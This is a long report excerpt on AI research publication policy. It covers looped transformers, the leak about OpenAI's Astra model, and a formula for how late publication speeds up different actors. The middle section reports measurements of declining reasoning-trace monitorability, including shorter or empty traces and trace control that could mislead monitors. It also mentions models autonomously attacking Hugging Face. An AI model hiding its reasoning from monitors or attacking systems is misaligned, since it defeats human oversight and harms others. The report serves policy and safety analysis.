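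The industry as a whole became less open after R1. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. The researchers changed the questions and some of the companies between editions, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. The index also covers far more than recipes, but if an open recipe had made the leading companies feel free to disclose their methods, the later scores would probably show some sign of it.

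### How recurrent depth works

The basic idea of recurrent depth was public well before OpenAI used it. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers representing the token in its context and revises it for the next layer. An ordinary transformer uses each layer once per token, while a looped transformer runs the numbers through some of the layers more than once.

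Take a model with 24 layers whose designers run 8 of them four times. The other 16 run once, so each token goes through 16 + 8 × 4 = 48 layers. The model has an effective depth of 48, although it stores the weights of only 24 layers. For a model with $n$ layers, of which $k$ run $r$ times, the effective depth is

$$d = n + k(r-1)$$

Looping saves memory but not arithmetic per token, since running one layer four times takes about as much arithmetic as running four different layers once. The computing savings that interest companies come from needing fewer tokens.

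Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares a model's reasoning trace to a scratchpad. A model can get only so far in one pass through its layers, so on a problem that takes many steps, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in for the next pass. A model with an effective depth of 24 that writes 1,000 tokens can apply up to 24,000 layers in sequence. At a depth of 48, it needs only 500 tokens to do the same. The deeper model does more of its reasoning in numbers that people can't readily read, which is why a technique for efficiency became a safety controversy. Researchers call reasoning done entirely in such numbers "neuralese".

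### What was public before Astra

Looping goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, as Maier (2026) notes in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), picks out two later papers. In one of them, *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Google researchers found that a model with $k$ layers looped $L$ times could nearly match an ordinary model with $k \times L$ layers on several reasoning tasks.

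The other paper, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues posted in February 2025, describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters. They reported that its scores on reasoning tests improved as they added loops, up to the point where it used as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model would. The outlet dates the paper to February 2026 and says the model matched the results of a 50-billion-parameter model, which is more than they claimed.

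By early 2025, any competent laboratory could read how to build a looped model, but it had some reason to doubt that the approach was worth the cost of training a leading model. Looped models trained from scratch had tended to fall behind ordinary ones with the same training budget. The method for making looping worthwhile at full scale remained unpublished, as did the fact that somebody had made it work.

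### How OpenAI's use of it came out

That fact became public through a leak. On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an innovative technique had improved the model's performance but would make Astra and similar models reveal less of their thinking. According to Hashim, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had identified the technique as recurrent depth.

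Jakub Pachocki replied on X the next day. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence, but said the depth of the model's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". By his reasoning, a model whose computation in one step is at most about twice as deep as that of GPT-4, a 2023 model, must still write down much of its work. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*.

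Pachocki's number is hard to use because it compares one undisclosed depth with another. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture when it released the model in 2023, citing both competition and safety. Pachocki also did not say how many layers Astra loops, how often it loops them, or how OpenAI trained it to benefit from the loops. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the same post.

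Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", as quoted in TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The worry makes sense, since rivals who believed that OpenAI had gained its advantage by giving up readable reasoning might do the same. But the parity argument gives a different reason for disclosure. OpenAI disclosed a little because a leak had left people with what it considered a false impression, not because rivals had caught up.

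Several safety experts shared the fear of imitation and blamed OpenAI for it. They told Kahn that they worried less about Astra's own legibility than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to follow and loop more until nobody could read the models' reasoning at all. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Reading the models' reasoning traces was one of the only ways to find out what had happened.

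Pachocki had signed a position paper in July 2025 that asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning and to publish the results. OpenAI published such results for Astra, reporting its safety measurements at length without disclosing the architecture.

### Did looping make Astra harder to monitor?

OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, that by its own measurements the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. Most of the decline came from shorter traces that left out the evidence a monitor needs. Some traces were empty or nearly empty.

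Astra had also become better at controlling the form of its traces. OpenAI told models to write their traces in odd ways, such as alternating capital and small letters throughout, and counted how often they complied while working on a problem. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent. A model with this kind of control could also write traces that mislead a monitor.

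OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain this increase in control, but that assurance covers only one of the measurements. The company also found that Astra could do much more than earlier models without writing a trace, and that the gain in control accompanied this ability. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggested that the length of task Astra could manage without a trace, measured by the time a person would need, had grown about tenfold. Looping is designed to increase how much a model can do before it writes anything, so it may well explain at least part of that growth.

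Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the overall decline in monitorability to the models' growing intelligence and not to architecture, Gizmodo reported. Pachocki had likewise written that monitoring of reasoning was getting weaker "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", in a passage that Reece (2026) quotes in *Astra*. Both men work for OpenAI, whose design was being criticized. But Raschka (2026), an independent writer, also treated it as an open question whether looping had anything to do with hidden reasoning in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, and a week after the leak he still referred to "architecture rumors".

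The best public measurements come from a much smaller model. In November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released a looped model with a research variant that lets users change the number of loops. *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Mini, a looped AI model* (Paul, 2026) summarises the company's tests. When the variant ran its layers once, it could solve problems without a reasoning trace that take a person about 16 seconds. When it ran them three times, it could solve problems that take a person about 37 seconds. Its traces became shorter with more loops but stayed readable, and it showed no greater tendency to sabotage its tasks.

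Those results give the sceptics some support. Tripling the passes multiplied the time by 2.3, well short of tenfold. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, and if large models respond to looping roughly as this small one did, then looping probably accounts for a minority of Astra's gain. Both conditions are uncertain. A far more capable model might gain much more from each extra pass, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare Astra with a version without loops. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing that comparison.

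### The newcomers publish first

Within twelve weeks of the leak, two other developers had released looped models and explained how they work. Thinking Machines Lab was first, on 20 November. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) has sections on the looping design, the training and the effects on monitoring, and the company released the weights of both the main model and the research variant. In the terms used for R1, this was an open-weight release with much of the recipe published.

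It did not bring parity with Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gave the model 20 points on its general index of intelligence, against 28 for GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 models. The model's strength is efficiency, as it matched Qwen3.8 27B, an ordinary model of about the same total size, with roughly 2.8 times less computation despite writing 38 per cent more tokens.

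The Chinese company Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, went further on 23 November, when it announced GLM-5.4, a flagship model with 750 billion parameters. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes the company's description of a group of layers that "runs for multiple iterations" to make the network deeper without adding parameters. Z.ai converted its existing GLM-5 base model into this looped design by further training, which avoided the known weakness of looped models trained from scratch.

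Z.ai also explained what had gone wrong on the way, and Maier sets out three of its fixes:

- When the second pass simply overwrote the results of the first, the numbers grew from pass to pass and the later layers received inputs unlike any they had seen in training. Z.ai added a gate that decides, for each token and each pass, how much of the new result to keep.
- A model stores information about earlier tokens so that it need not process them again, and a simple loop would double that store. In GLM-5.4 the second pass reuses what the first pass selected and adds only a short window of its own, 128 tokens long.
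- The base model chooses which earlier tokens to consult for each new one. The second pass reuses the first pass's choice, which according to Z.ai works almost as well as choosing again.

Details like these help a team put an idea into practice. A team that had read only the research papers might have lost weeks to the first problem alone.

The evidence that the method works is weaker. Z.ai compared a looped and an ordinary model with 30 billion parameters each, and used about 10 per cent more computing to train the looped one. The looped model solved 30.4 per cent of the problems on the 2025 AIME and the ordinary one 19.2 per cent. On graduate-level science questions the scores were 56.3 and 47.6 per cent. The looped model also produced between 2 and about 15 per cent fewer tokens, mostly because its traces were shorter. The extra training could explain part of the improvement, and an improvement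 on such a weak baseline may not hold for a model 25 times as large.

Z.ai claimed that its flagship, GLM-5.4, was comparable in intelligence to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but published no benchmark scores at launch. It did report that GLM-5.4 beat its predecessor in 51 per cent of comparisons and lost in 23 per cent, without saying what the tasks were or who judged them. As of 27 November it had not released the weights, but said it would do so after "necessary safety hardening". GLM-5.4 is therefore closer to an open recipe than to an open model, and nobody outside the company can yet confirm that it matches rival models.

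The effective depths of the published models follow from the formula above:

| Model | Layers | Layers in the loop | Passes | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues' research model, February 2025 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 132 |
| Inkling 2 Mini, November 2026 | 24 | 12 | 3 | 48 |
| GLM-5.4, November 2026 | 78 | 28 | 2 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | "Within a factor of two of GPT-4" |

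The two commercial models with known designs loop far less than the 2025 research model. That fits OpenAI's account of a cautious step, though it proves nothing about Astra. The gap may not last, since Z.ai plans to build larger models with deeper loops, according to 新智元's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026).

The same article describes a newcomer that instead became less open. FaceMind, a Chinese start-up, published a paper on looped models in June 2026, well before the Astra leak. In late November, its technical report on a *General Looped Model* appeared online briefly before the company withdrew it without a detailed explanation. Newcomers may also become more careful about publishing once they think they have something to protect.

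OpenAI has updated its Astra system card several times since the release. By the end of September it had revised its account of the alignment tests, corrected some health scores and added new products to the card, but none of the changes it lists are about architecture. The fuller explanation that Pachocki promised does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. For now, an outsider who wants to build a looped model can learn more from Thinking Machines Lab and Z.ai than from OpenAI, whose model made the technique famous.

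## How much does late publication speed up each actor?

Thinking Machines Lab and Z.ai have already explained how to build a looped model, so a full paper from OpenAI would now help some readers a great deal and others hardly at all. The same would have been true of a paper on o1 after DeepSeek published R1. Estimating the total effect of late publication therefore requires estimating the effect on each actor separately and adding up the results.

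### The time that a recipe saves

The model below is this reference's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It uses three quantities, measured in months:

- $N$ is the date on which an actor would have had the capability without the publication.
- $P$ is the date on which the developer publishes.
- $a$ is the actor's absorption time, which is how long it needs to turn a published recipe into a working model.

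With the recipe, the actor can have the capability at $P + a$. Publication therefore speeds it up by

$$g = \max\big(0,\ N-(P+a)\big)$$

The gain can't be negative, because an actor that would finish sooner on its own can ignore the paper. The total effect is the sum of these gains over all actors, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$ for how much harm a month's earlier arrival by that actor would do:

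$$A = \sum_i w_i\, g_i$$

Suppose a rival catches up at month 0 without publishing anything (closed parity), and the developer publishes its recipe the same day, so $P = 0$. The rival already has the capability, so it gains nothing, assuming it knows the method as well as the developer does. A funded follower, such as a start-up with plenty of chips, would have needed six months to develop the capability alone but needs only three to absorb the recipe, so it gains three months. A university group would have needed 18 months alone but needs only six to absorb the recipe, so it gains 12. An actor without the computing power to train such a model gains nothing, whatever anyone publishes.

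Now that the rival has succeeded, publishing the method no longer speeds it up, but would still speed up the follower and the university group by as much as before. Step 2 of the parity argument, that the lead has ended, is therefore true only of the rival.

Waiting until the rival catches up still reduces the total speed-up from publication. If the developer had published when it launched the model, eight months before parity ($P = -8$), and the rival also needed three months to absorb a recipe, the rival would have gained five months, the follower 11 and the university group 20. The unweighted total would have been 36 months, compared with 15 at parity. Waiting longer would reduce the total further. The follower's gain reaches zero if the developer publishes three months after parity, and the university group's reaches zero after 12.

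### If the rival has released something too

In open-recipe parity, the rival publishes its own method at month 0. Without help from the first developer, the follower can then have the capability at month 3 and the university group at month 6, so these are their new values of $N$. A second recipe that takes just as long to absorb doesn't speed up either of them. But working from both recipes may be faster, for example if the second explains a failure that the first leaves out. If the second recipe saves a month of absorption, each gains a month.

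| Actor | $N$ | $a$ | Gain, closed parity | $N$ after the rival publishes | Gain from an equivalent second recipe | Gain if it saves a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Funded follower | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| University group | 18 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Actor without the computing power | – | – | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Open-weight parity lies between these cases, and the result depends on what "having the capability" means. If an actor only wants to use a reasoning model and has hardware that can run the rival's model, the rival's release brings $N$ down to roughly zero, and a training recipe then adds nothing.

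An actor that wants to train its own model, and later a better one, still needs a method. The actor can distil from the rival's model, as DeepSeek did when it trained six smaller models on R1's outputs, and can compare its own attempts with a working example. If this reduces the follower's $N$ from six months to four and the university group's from 18 to nine, and absorption times stay the same as before, the first developer's recipe would save the follower one month and the university group three. These savings are much smaller than in closed parity.

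The formula treats each actor's plans as fixed, but a rival that reads the recipe may also change its strategy. The values of $a$ have to come from actual replication attempts, which can be much slower or faster than a developer expects.

### How much should each month count?

So far we have given a month gained by a university group the same weight as a month gained by a leading rival. Few people who mainly fear a race between the leading developers would accept that. The next table shows the results under three sets of weights, with a month gained by the rival as the unit. For open-recipe parity, we assume that the second recipe saves a month.

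| What matters | Weights (rival, follower, university group) | Total if published at launch | Total at closed parity | Total at open-recipe parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only the race at the front | 1, 0.05, 0 | 5.55 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| The pace of the whole field | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Every actor equally | 1, 1, 1 | 36 | 15 | 2 |

With the first set of weights, publishing at closed parity does about 3 per cent of the harm of publishing at launch, so the parity argument is close to correct and even a modest benefit would justify a paper. With equal weights, it does 42 per cent. Two people could therefore agree on every date in the example and still disagree about whether to publish, because one worries about the leading developers and the other about everyone who might eventually have the capability.

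The number of actors can matter as much as the weights. With forty university groups instead of one, their combined term under the second set of weights would rise from 1.2 to 48. This overstates the effect, because forty groups that reproduce the same model in the same month do not advance the field forty times as far as one. Each additional group should count for less than the one before, unless the concern is that any one of them might misuse or lose control of the model.

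Gaining a month on one capability does not bring every later capability forward by a month. A follower that learns to train reasoning models three months sooner may still have to wait for the same chips or the same next discovery. This is a reason to choose low weights for acceleration hazard. The weight might even be negative for an actor that would use the capability mainly to make AI systems safer.

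### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

For misuse hazard, Shevlane and Dafoe treat the terms in more detail, asking whether publishing research helps people who would do harm with it more than people who would prevent the harm. Their first factor, "counterfactual possession", is whether an attacker would have had the knowledge anyway, and it corresponds to $N$. They count knowledge that the attacker would discover independently or get from other attackers, but not knowledge it would get from another group's paper, so their $N$ would often be later than the one in the tables above.

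Their second factor, the capacity to absorb and apply research, corresponds to $a$. It depends on whether attackers read and understand the research, and on how much else they need to carry out an attack. Some papers contain everything required, while others are useless without a large investment. Research meant for defence can also help attackers, since they can learn from a detector's design what to avoid.

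Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same two factors to defenders and add others that apply only to defence: how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and what it would cost to put into use everywhere. All of these factors favour defenders when the flaw is in software. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

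Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often exploits weaknesses that, like flaws in physical locks, are harder to fix than flaws in software. For example, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that is very hard to change. Automatic detection is a limited defence. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, filtered its output through a detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect than the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

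The defenders in many of these cases are large technology companies whose own AI researchers could probably find the insight. Once competitors have caught up, these companies may already have it or be close, so a late paper saves them little time. It may still save a less capable attacker many months. Late publication could therefore be worse for the balance between attack and defence than early publication, even though it saves attackers less time.

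That conclusion depends on attackers being able to use the recipe. The "Goldilocks zone" varies in width. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an "Einstein case", in which only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so publication helps even very capable actors. A rival's independent success is good evidence that a training method is not an Einstein case. At the other extreme is the "script kiddie" case, named after amateurs who run other people's attack software without understanding it, where $a$ is close to zero for nearly everyone. Releasing open weights is fairly close to this case, but publishing a recipe for training a reasoning model is not.

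The would-be attackers most likely to benefit from a training recipe are therefore organisations with substantial resources but no leading AI laboratory, such as some states. The framework covers only deliberate harm, though its creators suggest extending it to careless users. It was not designed to measure the harm from a faster race, so this report has to use the weights above as a substitute.

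### Would others have done it anyway?

A developer can accept the formula and still defend step 3 of the parity argument by claiming that every $N$ is small. If others would soon have found the method anyway, a recipe saves them very little time.

The history of science gives this claim some support. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, according to a summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* The sociologist Robert Merton later called such cases "multiples". He thought that all discoveries were multiples in principle and that only those made once needed a special explanation, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Lemley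 draws on surveys of hundreds of significant technologies and finds that two or more independent teams produced almost all of them at nearly the same time.

Near-simultaneous discovery also happens in machine learning. Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, and *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) notes that several laboratories arrived almost simultaneously at the learning architectures that came to dominate the field in the 2010s.

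But a list of multiples shows only that somebody else eventually made the same discovery. The parity argument holds only if they made it within about the time it takes to learn a published method. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, counts a discovery as a multiple even when a scientist unknowingly repeats it years later. By that standard, public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis are both multiples. Yet academics took about six years to publish the idea James Ellis had at GCHQ, and 16 to publish the attack that IBM's designers knew about in 1974. A paper from GCHQ in 1970 would have saved outside researchers several years.

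Merton wrote that discoveries are "inevitable" only under "still poorly identified" conditions, because historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. He warned that if a funder supported fewer teams, the discovery might well not come in a given period. This caveat applies to AI, where thousands of people can test an idea on a small model but only a few companies can test it in a leading one. An insight that shows up only at full scale therefore has far fewer potential discoverers.

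### How often does anyone repeat a discovery?

Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's can't show how common multiples are, because nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries that only one team made. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on innovation, collects studies that try to count both:

- In 1966, 63 per cent of 1,947 surveyed scientists and mathematicians said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. But only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project, which suggests a risk of roughly 2.5 per cent per project.
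- In structural biology, where teams deposit protein structures in a shared database before publication, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.
- Among US patents, at most about 0.02 per cent led to an official decision about which of two inventors came first.

If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea in an average scientific paper is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. Important ideas are more likely to be published by somebody else. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. By the review's calculation, a yearly chance of 10 per cent would reduce the chance of a 20-year gap to 12 per cent. According to the review, there is likely to be a lot of redundancy for ideas that people can recognise as important in advance,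 and little for those whose importance becomes clear only later.

A way to make language models reason was as visibly important as any idea in the field, especially after o1 had shown that it could work. The yearly chance that a given well-funded laboratory would find it must have been far above 10 per cent, but the formula's estimate of the time saved depends heavily on how far above. Suppose that the follower in the example has the same chance of success every month. If its chance of succeeding within a year is about 89 per cent, its average wait is six months and the recipe saves it three or four months on average. If the yearly chance is 50 per cent, the average wait is about 18 months and the recipe saves about 15. A developer cannot learn from any historical study which of those two figures is right for its competitors.

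Multiples are also hard to count within AI. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. He looked for pairs from the same year, by different authors, that later papers had built on in nearly the same way. Only 162 pairs passed his filters, and only four of those were on the same topic. He took the method from Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, which found that such pairs are easy to overlook in other sciences. The ten papers on which its measure of disruptiveness disagreed most with the standard one all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs, although it also used that term when a single team split its discovery between two papers.

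Huang suggests that AI researchers post their work online so quickly that the second team sees the first team's paper, cites it and builds on it, so a parallel discovery looks like one team following the other. He does not conclude from the low count of parallel discoveries that researchers seldom have the same idea. If he is right, the count is low partly because researchers publish so quickly, and it is weak evidence of how fast competitors would find a method that its owner kept secret.

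Recurrent depth is a better test, because the competitors did not have OpenAI's paper. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of Raschka's article on Astra, includes ByteDance's Ouro and Google's Mixture-of-Recursions among earlier looped designs, so at least two very large companies had worked on the idea. On 10 September 2026, nine days after the leak, 第一财经's *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* reported a broker's statement that Z.ai had made effective depth a priority and completed preliminary experiments. That would be remarkably quick if the leak had prompted the work, so Z.ai had probably started earlier. Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, a looped model, in November, so a recipe from OpenAI in September could have saved it at most 12 weeks on a model of that kind, minus the time needed to absorb the recipe. The saving might have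 been much larger for a model as good as Astra, which Z.ai has not shown.

### The trouble with "anyway"

Even where the claim is roughly right, it tends to rely on more certainty than anyone has about how long a follower would take without the recipe. Suppose a developer's best guess is that a follower would need three more months on its own, and three months to absorb the recipe. The formula gives a gain of zero. But if the follower is equally likely to need one month or five on its own, the recipe saves either nothing or two months, for an average of one month. The errors don't cancel, because the recipe can't slow down a follower that is faster than expected. A developer that uses only its best guess will therefore underestimate the effect, and the error grows with the uncertainty of the guess.

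The follower's $N$ also depends on what the leading developers do. When a product succeeds, investors fund competitors and engineers learn which line of research deserves their time. Others would have trained reasoning models "anyway" in 2025 partly because OpenAI had released o1 in 2024. Any one company probably has little influence on the rest when many developers are close to the front, but at the moment of parity there may be only two.

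Secrecy can slow independent discovery. The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, and New Things Under the Sun describes a study in which the topics of the two camps' papers grew less similar each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied at length. Competing AI companies are much less isolated, since their staff change jobs and their products are on sale. But if the leading laboratories publish less and less, each may make more discoveries that the others would not soon make themselves, and it becomes riskier to assume that a given secret will not last long.

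The claim is weakest when several developers rely on it at once. Suppose two companies hold the same unpublished method, and each expects the other to publish today. Each correctly calculates that its own paper would not speed up the follower or the university group. Both publish, and the follower gets the capability three months sooner than if neither had, while the university group gets it 12 months sooner. Neither company counts these speedups in its decision, which is the practical reason for Shevlane and Dafoe's rule that a developer should choose as if it were deciding for the whole field.

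## Does equal performance mean equal knowledge?

The two companies in the last example hold the same method, so neither would learn anything from the other's paper. In practice, outsiders, and usually the companies too, see only that two models score about the same. Step 2 of the parity argument is that the rival must therefore know what the leader knows. But the rival may have taken a different route, trained on the leader's outputs, used far more computing power, or found a method that will stop improving sooner. In each of these cases, the rival already has the capability it has shown, but the leader's method could still help it reach the next one sooner.

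The tie may be partly luck. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets some starting values and the order of the examples. On a test of 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. The variation between runs was roughly twice as large. These runs trained only a small add-on to an existing model, so large runs may vary less. Still, a tie between two models, each trained once, is weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

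### Matching a score without the insight

Several teams have applied reinforcement learning to the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which makes their methods easy to compare. DeepSeek's run reached 47 per cent on the 2024 AIME. *DAPO* (2025) reports 50 per cent in half as many training steps, using a modified form of GRPO. *VAPO* (2025), which restores the reward-predicting second network that GRPO had removed, reports reaching 50 per cent in 60 per cent of DAPO's steps and finishing at 60.4 per cent. At 50 per cent, the two methods would have looked equal, although they differ in a basic component and in how high they can score. VAPO also used DAPO's looser upper limit on updates, and without it the model reached only 46 per cent. Developers with different methods can therefore learn a lot from each other's papers even when their scores match.

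A rival may also catch up for reasons unrelated to any one method. Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1 before leaving OpenAI, thinks Google caught up because OpenAI made mistakes and moved too slowly while Google made many good decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. If he is right, Google's success is poor evidence that it has any particular OpenAI insight.

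Distillation can give a developer a better score than the original method would. *DeepSeek-R1* reports results for both on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47 per cent on a mathematics test. When trained on R1's outputs instead, it scored 72.6 per cent. On a programming test the scores were 40.2 and 57.2 per cent. A developer that had only copied R1's outputs would have looked far ahead of one that had followed DeepSeek's recipe, while knowing much less about how to train a reasoning model. Its lack of knowledge would matter once it had no stronger model to copy. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits may still require better base models and more reinforcement learning.

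Hiding the reasoning traces makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a model that reconstructs a plausible trace from a question and its final answer. The researchers applied it to answers from GPT-5.6 Luna, which does not show its traces, and didn't need to know how OpenAI had trained Luna. A student model trained on both the answers and the reconstructed traces scored 8.9 points higher on a set of school mathematics problems than one trained on the answers alone, and 6.4 points higher on a harder set.

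Computing power can also make up for missing knowledge. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effect of computing power from those of the release date and the developer. Some developers used computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Within companies, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. But computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models, so two leading developers may perform equally well largely because they used similar amounts of it.

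A rival that spends more to match the leader's performance has a lot to gain from the leader's training methods. In these data, ten times the computing power raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50 per cent correct to about 69. If the leader's methods made the rival ten times as efficient, the rival could expect a similar gain without buying more chips. This is a rough guide at best, because Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates for the size and training data of many private models. The margin of error for OpenAI is also so wide that the company may have had no advantage over small developers. The researchers left out reasoning models, and when they included ten, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on scale.

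### A tie that more computing power would break

A single comparison doesn't show how much further each method would improve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) investigates this for reasoning models. The experiments used more than 400,000 chip-hours, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek reported for R1, and on newer chips. Most of them trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The researchers varied one design choice at a time in runs of up to 16,000 chip-hours, then used their best combination, ScaleRL, in a run of 100,000.

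Every 100 steps, they measured how often the model solved 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted this curve to the results:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the share of attempts that succeed after $C$ chip-hours, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, which the model approaches but never passes. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of chip-hours at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A design choice that changes only $C_{\text{mid}}$ or $B$ affects how quickly the model approaches the same ceiling, while one that raises $A$ lets the model reach scores it otherwise couldn't reach with any amount of training.

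Suppose that a rival and a leader both start at 20 per cent and that $B$ is 2 for both. The rival's recipe has a ceiling of 60 per cent and a midpoint of 2,000 chip-hours. The leader's has a ceiling of 70 per cent but a midpoint of 3,000. These invented values give the following scores:

| Chip-hours | Rival's recipe (%) | Leader's recipe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 35 |
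| 4,000 | 52 | 52 |
| 8,000 | 58 | 64 |
| 16,000 | 59 | 68 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 70 |

At 4,000 chip-hours the recipes tie, and with less training the rival's looks better. The leader's recipe reaches 65 per cent after 9,000 chip-hours, but the rival's never does. If the leader publishes at the tie, it gives the rival a way past a limit the rival may not know about. That saves the rival all the time it would have needed to find another method, not just some extra training.

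Khatri and colleagues found differences of this kind. GRPO compares probabilities from two copies of the model that run on different software, and small rounding differences distort the comparison. When the researchers used more precise numbers in the final layer, a fix that the Chinese company MiniMax had already described, the ceiling rose from 52 to 61 per cent. The formula for limiting updates also changed the ceiling. Other choices, such as how to average over attempts or scale the rewards, mostly affected speed.

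Their fitted values also include a pair of curves that cross. Allowing the model to write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 61 to 64.5 per cent, but moved the midpoint from 2,542 chip-hours to 11,272. For any starting score up to 40 per cent, these values imply that the longer limit overtakes the shorter one between 28,000 and 50,000 chip-hours. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 points for the ceiling, so the 3.5-point difference is probably real.

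A particular choice may not always raise the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the complete ScaleRL recipe, the ceiling hardly changed, and most of the losses were in speed. Even the rounding fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it helped a larger one. Other parts of a good recipe can apparently compensate for a missing piece, so a rival may perform as well without having every insight.

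Estimating a ceiling also requires a lot of training. For the 100,000-hour run, the curve the researchers fitted to the first half predicted the second half well. But a power law, another common choice, implied a ceiling of 100 per cent when fitted to the same data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) argues that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably until a run is long enough to level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the reliability of such forecasts varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

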